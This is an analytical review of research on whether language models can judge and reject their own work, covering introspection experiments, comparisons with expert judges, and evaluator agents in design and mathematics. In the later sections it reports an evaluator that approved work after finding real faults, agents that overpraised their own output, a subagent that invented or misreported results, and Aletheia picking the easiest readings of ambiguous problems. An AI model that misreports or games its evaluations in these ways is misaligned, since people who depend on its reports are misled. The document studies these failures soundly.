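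The vector also affected how well models found errors in solutions supplied to them. On a set that includes Olympiad-level mathematics, adding it raised overall accuracy by about two points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. The effects were in the same directions on puzzle solutions that Tyen and colleagues collected. Steering with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the vector did more than push the model towards negative words. It sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions, but the errors it helped to catch outweighed the extra false rejections.

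These results show that the vector can change verdicts, but it is less clear how useful it would be to a system judging its own work. The models have more trouble recovering from their own mistakes than from planted ones. In ordinary runs on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of problems. Its final answer was right on only about one in nine of those, whereas it had recovered from more than half of the planted errors. The model would seldom make a mistake like the planted 3 + 4 = 6 itself, and it has to detect its natural errors using the same weights that produced them.

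Steering also helped less on ordinary problems. Adding the vector did not change the same 8-billion-parameter model's scores on four mathematics tests. The largest gain for any model was 6.6 points, or two more right answers on a test of 30 problems.

### A word the model did not choose

A model could also reject an output because it conflicts with what the model was about to write. Lindsey tested this at Anthropic with Claude models up to Opus 4.1 (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). Anthropic first announced the experiments in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

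The experimenter asked the model to reply to a sentence with the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident, whereas some of Cetoli's models had accepted responsibility for words that software inserted into their text.

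Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a direction for the concept of bread to the model's activations while it read the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. He had computed this direction by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. With this change, the model disowned the word less often. It also invented explanations for why bread had come to mind, though in one case it backed away from its explanation as too strange.

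The visible conversation was identical in both versions. If the model had judged the word only by rereading that text, it would have given the same answer both times, so its answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. Two controls support this interpretation. Adding an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, nor did adding the bread concept after the word had appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

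Lindsey describes the model as checking its earlier "intentions", meaning its internal prediction of what it would write. A weaker interpretation is that the model later works out afresh what it would have written. Adding the bread concept also changes how the model represents the sentence it has just read, and "bread" may be a natural reply given that altered representation. Both interpretations involve using an earlier internal state, but only the first requires a record of what the model was going to write. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between the two.

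Checking an output against the model's earlier activations can expose words that someone else inserted, but it has two limitations for a system that judges its own drafts. An evaluator in a fresh run has no earlier activations to consult. An output can also match what the model was going to write and still be wrong. If a model strongly expects to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, checking its earlier state would give it a reason to keep that answer.

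### How often models notice

Lindsey also asked models whether they could detect a concept added to their activations. Lindsey told the model that the experimenter might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

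With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A "yes" is therefore strong evidence of an injection. A "no" is weak evidence against one, because about 44% of the model's "no" answers would be wrong if an experimenter injected a concept in half of all trials.

The model sometimes denied an injection that was visibly affecting its words. After Lindsey injected "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did much worse when he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Two of 50 replies then suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He describes the ability as "highly unreliable" and notes that nothing like these injections happens in normal use.

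Later studies questioned what a successful report means, because injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 for this with unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained the apparent detection in its experiments. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same in small open models and noted that the problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

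*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, cites another experiment in which a model detected injections better than chance without having to answer yes or no. The paper's own tests found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Suppressing the internal directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%. Some failures to report may therefore come from how a model was trained to respond rather than from the absence of a signal.

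Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open models, but found that the models often detected something unusual without being able to identify it. The models then named a common, concrete concept unrelated to the injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even accurate detection involves knowledge of the model's own state, since a model could react to an irregularity and report it without representing it as internal.

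These follow-up studies concern injected concepts, so the evidence for the disowned-word effect still comes mainly from Lindsey's experiments. But Lederman and Mahowald's finding suggests how an evaluator could reject a draft and then give the wrong reason. The model could reject the draft because of an internal signal that something is wrong. If that signal didn't identify the fault, the model might explain the rejection by guessing a common one, such as vagueness or a missing source.

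### Testing a stated reason from the inside

When a model accepts a wrong answer, behavioural tests often can't show whether it lacked information about the error or had information that didn't affect its verdict. A probe can help separate these cases. If the probe distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question, and the model accepts both, then the model has information that its verdict does not reflect. Training it to use that information would probably help more than teaching it more facts.

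A researcher could also test a particular reason. Suppose an evaluator rejects the total for twelve pens because 36 + 5 is not 42. The researcher would first find a direction in the evaluator's activations that responds to faulty addition across many candidates. The researcher would then have the evaluator judge the same answer twice more, weakening that direction in one run and an unrelated direction by the same amount in the other. If the evaluator accepted the answer only in the first run, the faulty addition probably contributed to the original rejection.

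Unlike Rastogi's method of adding a missing fact, this method leaves the candidate unchanged, so the evaluator has no new text to react to. Both methods can miss a reason that was one of several. This one also requires a direction that represents faulty addition and little else, and, as with the critique vector, that is hard to establish. Phan and colleagues steered models' general tendency to find errors, and Lee and colleagues disabled a check with only one possible reason for rejection. Neither study tested which of several possible defects led a model to reject its own draft.

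## Comparison with human judges where there is no answer key

Researchers can train a probe for correctness only if they already know which answers are right. Short stories, website designs and research proposals have no answer key. To find out whether a model rejects the right ones, researchers compare its judgments with those of experts, who often disagree with one another.

### How to read an agreement rate

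Suppose a model and an expert each pick the better story in 100 pairs, and they agree on 70. If two experts agree on 72, the model's choices are almost as close to an expert's as another expert's would be. If two experts agree on 95, the model is a poor substitute for an expert.

Some simple arithmetic shows the size of the difference. Assume that each pair has a favourite, the story most experts would choose, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both pick the favourite or both miss it, which has the probability

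q² + (1 − q)²

If a model picks the favourite with probability m, its probability of agreeing with an expert is mq + (1 − m)(1 − q). Setting this to 70% gives the last column of the table.

| Two experts agree | An expert picks the favourite | The model picks the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 83% | 80% |
| 95% | 97% | 71% |

The model matches the majority's preference nearly as often as a typical expert does when experts agree 72% of the time. When they agree 95% of the time, however, the model differs from the majority in 29% of pairs, compared with 3% for an expert.

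A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. In the first case, experts agree with one another only 72% of the time, but a judge that always picked the option most experts prefer would agree with a single expert 83% of the time. So a model that exceeds the experts' own agreement rate may just be more consistent than they are.

Researchers often correct for agreement by chance with a statistic called kappa:

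(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means that two judges agree no more often than they would by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, then 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44 and 95% gives 0.90.

### Judging stories

For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues worked with eight creative-writing experts to devise 14 yes-or-no tests of a short story, such as whether its sensory details make its world believable. Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each generated twelve from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. Three experts read each story without knowing its source.

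The average kappa among the experts was 0.41, ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 across tests. They agreed more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Three language models applied the same tests, and none had an average kappa above 0.04 with the experts' majority verdict. Each model judged its own twelve stories and 36 by other authors, and the averages combine the two, so they are weak evidence of how well a model judges its own work.

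*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, points out that the experts agreed only moderately with one another, so there was no consensus for a judge to match reliably. But that doesn't fully explain the models' poor results as judges, because they missed even a large difference in the experts' verdicts. The experts passed the *New Yorker* stories on 85% of the tests and the models' stories on 9% to 30%. A judge that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed all the others would have matched an individual expert's verdict about 80% of the time.

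Later studies tested newer models on other people's stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Reddit readers instead of expert opinions. It collected 2,480 pairs of stories written for the same prompt, where one story had clearly received more votes, and balanced the pairs so that a judge could not succeed just by preferring longer stories. The best model not trained for this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. Much smaller models reached 78% after training on about 44,000 earlier pairs.

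Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five sets of comparisons, four judged by experts and one by a crowd. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 41%, largely because it chose machine-written text over human writing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 64%, and a small model that the researchers trained on professional editors' corrections scored 74%.

In both studies, the most accurate judge gave a score without reasons. It is unclear whether writing reasons helps. In *LitBench*, a judge trained to write reasons before its verdict scored 72%, six points below the best judges that gave none. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, adding written reasons to the training data raised a larger model's score from 58% to between 67% and 70%, but that was still below the small model's score.

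Comparing a model's reasons with experts' reasons could show whether it names the same weaknesses they do. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes 500 story pairs for which professional screenwriters recorded a preference and a detailed explanation. However, the paper's accuracy measure compares only the model's preferences with the screenwriters', not their reasons.

### Choosing among a model's drafts

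A model that rejects its own drafts ranks texts by a single author, which is a different task from comparing human and machine writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a common scoring method on both kinds of comparison. The method picked the better story in 94% of pairs when models had written both, but in only 54% when a human had written one of them. A model that undervalues human writing may therefore still rank machine-written drafts well. However, the paper's own trained judge had trouble picking the best of several good, similar stories, which is the usual task in best-of-N selection.

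Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, got a much worse result with Llama 3.3 70B. It graded 100 human stories and 100 stories by five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none of its own. It gave every machine-written story the top grade for creativity. Human readers gave those stories an average of 3.27 out of 5, not significantly different from the 3.16 they gave the human ones. A system that used Llama's grades to choose among such drafts would have to pick at random because they would all tie.

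Llama's grades for the human stories did vary, but their rank correlation with readers' grades was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even an excellent judge would have matched them only loosely. Still, Llama seems to have judged creativity by different criteria than readers did. Its creativity grades were most closely related to how elaborate a story was and were unrelated to its surprise grades, whereas readers' creativity grades rose with both novelty and surprise.

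Two studies tested whether people prefer the drafts that a trained judge selects. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of their trained judges picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the judge's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices were no better than chance. Even 57% looks low for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, unless readers seldom agree about such stories.

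The evidence from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* is stronger because it comes from nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts, and versions of the same models trained as editors produced 20 revisions of each. The researchers' trained judge then chose one of the 20. The writers ranked this choice against the original draft and a randomly chosen revision, with 1 as the best rank. The average ranks were 1.58 for the judge's choice, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original. Revision alone helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the judge's selection.

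The judge's preferences were also more reliable when the gap between its scores was larger. An individual writer agreed with it 55% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A system could therefore reject a draft only when the gap is large and ask a person about the rest.

In both experiments, a separate model trained on human preferences rejected the outputs, so neither shows a generator judging its own work. *Fabula* (2026) describes a storytelling tool whose model does evaluate its own text, using questions drawn from narrative theory. Its developers assumed that the model's ratings would correlate well with those of human users. The results with untrained judges show why that assumption needs testing.

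### A model that ranks its own research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) came closer to testing self-rejection directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed research projects on seven topics in language processing, then chose among them through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Experts reviewed the winners without knowing where they came from.

The model wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them, yet new batches contained more and more duplicates. Separate software had to remove the duplicates by measuring similarity. Generating more ideas therefore added few new options, however well the model could rank them.

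The study's first author also picked proposals from the same pool, and only 17 of his 49 choices were among the model's 49. Reviewers scored both sets, along with proposals by human experts, from 1 to 10. The model's choices scored 0.24 points higher overall than the human proposals, which was not significant. The author's choices scored 0.66 points higher, which was significant. This suggests that the model had passed over some of its better ideas, though the comparison relies on one person's selection. The reviewers did not score a random sample of the remaining ideas, so the study can't show whether the model's ranking was better than choosing at random.

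Si and colleagues also measured how often judges agreed on which human and AI ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. When they split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude's pairwise ranking agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, a difference of about two ideas. The experts agreed so little that this measure can hardly distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

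The same ranking method did much better on other people's work. When Si and colleagues rewrote conference papers as proposals, Claude picked the accepted one from a pair 71.4% of the time. But the conference reviewers had seen finished experiments, and their verdicts were more consistent (71.9% on the same measure of agreement), so the difference does not show that Claude is worse at judging its own work.

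The question remains open for newer models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies from 2026 in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty, compared ideas less well than experts did, or rated unsound ideas as sound.

### Predicting which ideas will succeed

When experts rate a research proposal, they are predicting how the research will turn out, and doing the research tests that prediction. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned projects proposed by either an expert or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the results blind. Compared with the scores reviewers had given the original proposals, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. A model that agreed perfectly with the original reviewers would have made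 the same mistake they did.

Experimental results can partly replace the missing answer key. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compares an AI system with human experts at predicting which of two ideas from published papers performed better on a set of tests. The system was based on a specially trained GPT-4.1, and the researchers used papers that appeared after the model's training data ended so that it could not have read the answers. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas in language processing, far more often than the 25 experts who took part. The system mainly judged people's ideas, though the study also included some generated by AI.

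*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for a similar task, again on other people's ideas, and proposes using them to shortlist a generator's output. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge to predict which of two papers will receive more citations. Citations are easy to count, but they depend partly on how fashionable a topic is, so predicting that an idea will receive few of them does not identify a defect in it.

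### AARON and The Painting Fool

Long before language models existed, researchers in computational creativity, the study of programs that make art, music or stories, called for programs that could judge their own work. One of their main examples was AARON, a drawing program that the British painter Harold Cohen began in the early 1970s and developed until his death in 2016. AARON composed pictures from rules that Cohen had written, but it could not judge whether a finished picture was bad. Cohen did that himself when he chose which pictures to exhibit.

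The computer scientist Simon Colton wanted his program, The Painting Fool, to take on more of that role. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008), he argued that people will not regard a program as creative unless it shows skill, imagination and appreciation. He used "appreciation" to mean a program's ability to assess the value of what it makes. He later worked with John Charnley and Alison Pease on "framing", the commentary a program supplies about its motives, intentions and methods, as a painter might explain a work in an exhibition catalogue.

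At an exhibition in Paris in 2013, a program called The Painting Fool made portraits of visitors. It set its "mood" from the emotional tone of newspaper articles, and when the tone was bleak enough, it refused to paint and quoted a phrase from an article as its reason. Otherwise, it chose an adjective for the portrait to convey. A neural network that linked images to adjectives then estimated how well the finished portrait conveyed that adjective, and the program told the sitter the result.

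The program's stated reason for refusing was faithful, because it came from the same calculation that caused the refusal. But it was a poor reason, since a gloomy newspaper has no bearing on whether a portrait would be good. The check on the finished portrait was closer to judgement, because the program compared the work with an aim it had set beforehand.

A program's framing of its own work does not have to be accurate. In *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity* (2012), Charnley, Pease and Colton noted that artists' accounts of their work can be vague or false, and they did not require programs to be more accurate. An invented account may make a picture more interesting to a gallery visitor, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know why a system discarded a draft.

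### Conformity and judgement

One objection to all these comparisons is that a judge can agree with experts without assessing quality. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* gives the example of Pangram, a commercial tool that detects machine-written text. Treating its output as a measure of quality gave a score of 65%, higher than any untrained language model, because experts usually preferred the human text. Pangram did little better than chance on the comparisons that did not involve telling human from machine writing.

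The result also depends on who is judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models imitated well-known authors. In blind comparisons, expert judges preferred the human versions 82.7% of the time when the models worked from prompts alone, but preferred the AI versions 62% of the time when models had been trained on the authors' complete works. Lay judges preferred the AI versions in both cases, so no model could have agreed with both groups about the prompted versions. *Art or Artifice?* similarly acknowledges that its panel's background in "highbrow" fiction may have built Western literary preferences into its tests.

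Si and colleagues add that a model could agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other, or more often, and still be a bad judge. Experts' errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out, but a model may rely on the same misleading feature every time.

But disagreement with experts isn't evidence of independent judgement either, since random choices would also differ from theirs. Researchers can check whether the disagreements are random by repeating the comparisons in fresh runs with the two texts in the opposite order. Suppose a model rejects the panel's favourite in 30 of 100 pairs. If it had been choosing at random, it would reject the same favourites again in only about 15 of those 30. If it does so in 28, it has a consistent preference, but the preference could still be a foolish one, such as always choosing the longer text.

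A consistent disagreement with the panel is defensible if evidence that the panel did not have supports it. For research ideas, experiments can provide this evidence. When two judges pick different winners, exactly one is right, so the GPT-4.1 system that outperformed the human experts must have been right in most cases where they differed. Scoring it by agreement with the experts would have counted those correct predictions as errors.

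Stories have no answer key, but a critic's objection can still be tested. If a model rejects a human panel's favourite story because the ending is rushed, an editor could rewrite the ending in one copy and make a change of similar size elsewhere in another. New readers who don't know about the objection would then compare each copy with the original. If they preferred the new ending but were indifferent to the other change, the model would have found a weakness that the panel missed or forgave. Asking the panel to read the model's explanation and reconsider would be a weaker test, because models can produce fluent arguments for choices they never made.

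Zhong and colleagues tested whether research proposals that differ from human choices are overlooked opportunities. They had models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature published up to 2025, then compared them with human papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weaker rather than ahead of their time.

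Those experts may share their field's prejudices, and they were predicting success rather than observing it. But in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, experts erred in the other direction, overrating the language model's ideas before anyone tried them.

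## Reports from working systems

Developers who use a model to build a website or prove a theorem have to act on its judgements by sending a draft back, publishing it or giving up. Their reports cover longer and more realistic tasks than laboratory tests do, but usually lack controls, so it is harder to tell what caused a result.

### A separate critic for web design

In March 2026, Anthropic published engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of using Claude to design web pages and build applications. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* also covers Rajasekaran's work. Rajasekaran used agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. When asked to grade their own work, the agents tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where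 no test can settle whether a page looks polished or generic.

Rajasekaran split the work between two agents, a generator and an evaluator. Separating them did not in itself remove the leniency, which is unsurprising because the own-error effect that Jin and colleagues measured also appears in fresh runs. But new instructions could make the separate evaluator sceptical, which was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

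The evaluator scored each page on four criteria. Design quality meant that colours, type, layout and images formed a coherent whole. Originality meant that the page showed deliberate choices, and pages lost marks for stock components and clichés of machine-made design, such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered technical details such as spacing and contrast, and functionality covered whether users could find their way around. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality. Examples with detailed scores brought the evaluator's grades closer to Rajasekaran's preferences.

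In each round, the evaluator explored the page in a browser, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or switched to a different one. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours. Scores generally rose over the rounds before levelling off.

Some of the improvement came from the criteria rather than from rejection. The generator received them too, and its first pages, produced before any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without them. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem with Self-Refine. The wording of the criteria also shaped the designs. Describing the best designs as "museum quality" pushed them towards looking alike.

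In one run, Rajasekaran asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a polished but predictable dark landing page. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways between rooms.

The system discarded its ninth page, although the page had no obvious defect. The generator had instructions to change direction if an approach wasn't working, and the criteria rewarded originality, so a low originality score may have prompted the change. Rajasekaran's account doesn't link the change to any particular score or criticism. A developer could test whether the critique prompted it by repeating the tenth round many times, half with the real critique and half with a critique of some other page. If the generator started over equally often in both cases, the content of the critique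 would not explain the decision.

Rajasekaran also regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A developer could keep every version and have the evaluator choose at the end, but the evaluator's scores generally rose from round to round, so it might well have chosen the last version anyway.

### Finding a fault and approving the work

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, which expanded a short request into a full specification. The generator built the application in stages, and before each stage it agreed in writing with the evaluator on what the finished part had to do. One stage, the level editor of a program for making video games, had 27 conditions. The evaluator then tested the running application by clicking through it as a user would. If the work scored below a fixed threshold on any criterion, the stage failed and the generator received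 the evaluator's critique.

In early runs, Claude's evaluator found real faults, then argued that they were not serious and approved the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similarly noticed a missing database check but scored the two attempts equally. Claude's evaluator also tended to test only superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, its grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features buried deep in the application.

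Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent on the same one-sentence request for a game maker, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's application looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, though with flaws such as a wall too high to jump over.

With the newer Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the model could do reliably alone, but it still found important gaps on harder ones. When the system built a music-production program, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It helped less with the music itself because Claude cannot hear.

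An evaluator should help less as the generator improves. If 98% of the generator's work is already good, an evaluator that accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work raises the share of good work among accepted outputs to only 99.5%, and about six in seven of the outputs it rejects are good.

One developer's account can show that a failure happens and that a remedy sometimes works. The reports that Claude praises its own work are fairly credible because they are unflattering to Anthropic's product. But the account gives no rates for self-praise or mistaken approval. Rajasekaran also tuned the evaluator to personal taste and then judged the results by the same taste, so another person might have preferred the ninth museum page.

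The game-maker comparison also changed several things at once, since the full system had an evaluator, a longer specification and a much larger budget. Twenty attempts by the single agent would have cost no more than one run of the full system, and one of them might have produced a playable game. Without comparing the full system to those twenty attempts, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad work.

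### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Correctness is better defined in mathematics than in design, although experts may need weeks to check a result. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all run on a Gemini model. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs minor ones. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the system's ability to report failure as a key feature because it saves researchers' time.

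Feng and colleagues noticed that a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing if they separated its final answer from the long reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that the earlier reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong answer. Either would give a fresh evaluator an advantage even though it uses the same weights.

The largest test used problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website, which collects them, listed 700 as open in December 2025. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia all 700 and had mathematicians grade the answers it returned as potentially correct.

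| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers it returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the graded answers, 68.5% were wrong and only 13 (6.5%) were correct in a meaningful sense. Four of those 13 gave apparently new solutions to all or part of a problem. For the other nine, a solution was already in the literature.

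The verifier may have been useful despite these figures. If the system had no correct solution to any of the 488 problems for which it returned nothing, it withheld a wrong answer on 78% of the problems it failed to solve (488 of 625). Most of the answers it returned were still wrong, because it could solve so few of the problems.

Repeated attempts make a verifier more likely to pass a wrong proof. If it passes 5% of wrong proofs and the generator makes 20 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrong proof will pass.

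In the 50 answers that were technically correct but missed the point, Aletheia had answered a different question from the one Erdős meant, often a trivial one. Nobody had told the system which conventions the website used, so it could confuse two meanings of the same technical term. A verifier that reads the same problem statement lacks the information to catch this mistake. Feng and colleagues also found that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody had intended it.

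The mathematicians did not always agree either. Four of the five who graded Aletheia's original solution to one problem accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it relied on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling out the argument, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Feng and colleagues add that checking the proofs was easier and quicker than finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. At one stage they had counted nine new solutions instead of four.

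### Giving no answer

Aletheia's option to return no answer was more useful on easier problems. In a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. This test used a newer Gemini model than the Erdős study, so the difference in accuracy is not due to the problems alone.

Aletheia also attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the system on different Gemini models. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of one version's answers correct and five of the other's, so each version had approved at least one wrong answer. The team's headline result of six out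 of six counts only the better answer to each problem, as selected by people.

Before submitting the answers, the team had a Gemini model critique each one and then label it correct, wrong or fixable. The model rejected one version's answer to a seventh problem. It judged the other version's answer to Problem 7 fixable and revised it, but the experts still found a critical flaw. The argument used a counting rule that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof had not established. An evaluator can therefore be right that a proof needs work and still leave its worst error in place.

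It is hard to say how much the separate verifier contributed to Aletheia's successes. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered meaningfully to Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system using the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computation. But the comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers chose these problems for Aletheia's success on them. A fair comparison would also have included problems on which Aletheia had failed.

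### Manuscripts with and without a formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can replace the model's judgement of whether a proof is valid. A person or a model first translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language. The software then checks that every step follows from the accepted rules and rejects a proof with a gap, even if the text sounds convincing.

In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose proofs came from its AI system. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten results had Lean certificates. OpenAI's staff helped formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

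OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three published manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on reporting by Retraction Watch, explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to correct the proofs. The company attributed the discoveries to an internal audit, but it is unclear whether people or software found the errors.

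Lean would have rejected a formal version of the argument that depended on the wrong sign. The main advantage of a proof checker over a model that rereads its own work is that it rejects invalid steps, however persuasive they are. But the early corrections don't give an error rate for the unformalised manuscripts, because the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are only the ones OpenAI had dealt with after one day, and mathematicians may need months to assess the rest.

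The lack of a Lean version is not evidence that a proof is wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a correct proof may rely on results nobody has yet formalised. A Lean proof can also be valid but address the wrong question. Lean proofs would not have prevented Aletheia's 50 misreadings if the formal statements had repeated them. A Lean proof also cannot show whether a result is new.

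The size of the release also does not show how much the model rejected. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough. The model may have failed on the rest, or solved some of them in ways OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

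### Research agents that kept rejecting their own papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both the parts of a research paper that software can check and the choices that need judgement. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a prediction model had changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

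The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had their own reviewer, a fresh run given only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also found many of the faults that the human experts later found. On the personas paper, for example, both the expert and the AI reviewer objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied.

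The agents responded to these verdicts by adding qualifications, narrowing their claims and running extra checks, but they kept the same basic approach instead of starting again. This was partly because the reviewer listed fatal objections among many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Most of its verdicts were also "Weak Reject", which suggests a paper close to the standard, but the experts thought these papers were far below it. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on its opinion.

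The agents were too reluctant to abandon their papers, but they gave up on ideas too quickly. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them only on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. The agent working on changed data ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Some of the rejected ideas may have been sound, but nobody ran the larger experiments needed to find out.

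The agents did better when they could check a claim against their own data. A subordinate agent invented or misreported a result on five occasions, and the main agent caught it each time. In another case, a new experiment seemed to overturn an agent's negative finding. The agent checked the statistics, found an error, and rejected the new result, even though it would have made its paper more exciting.

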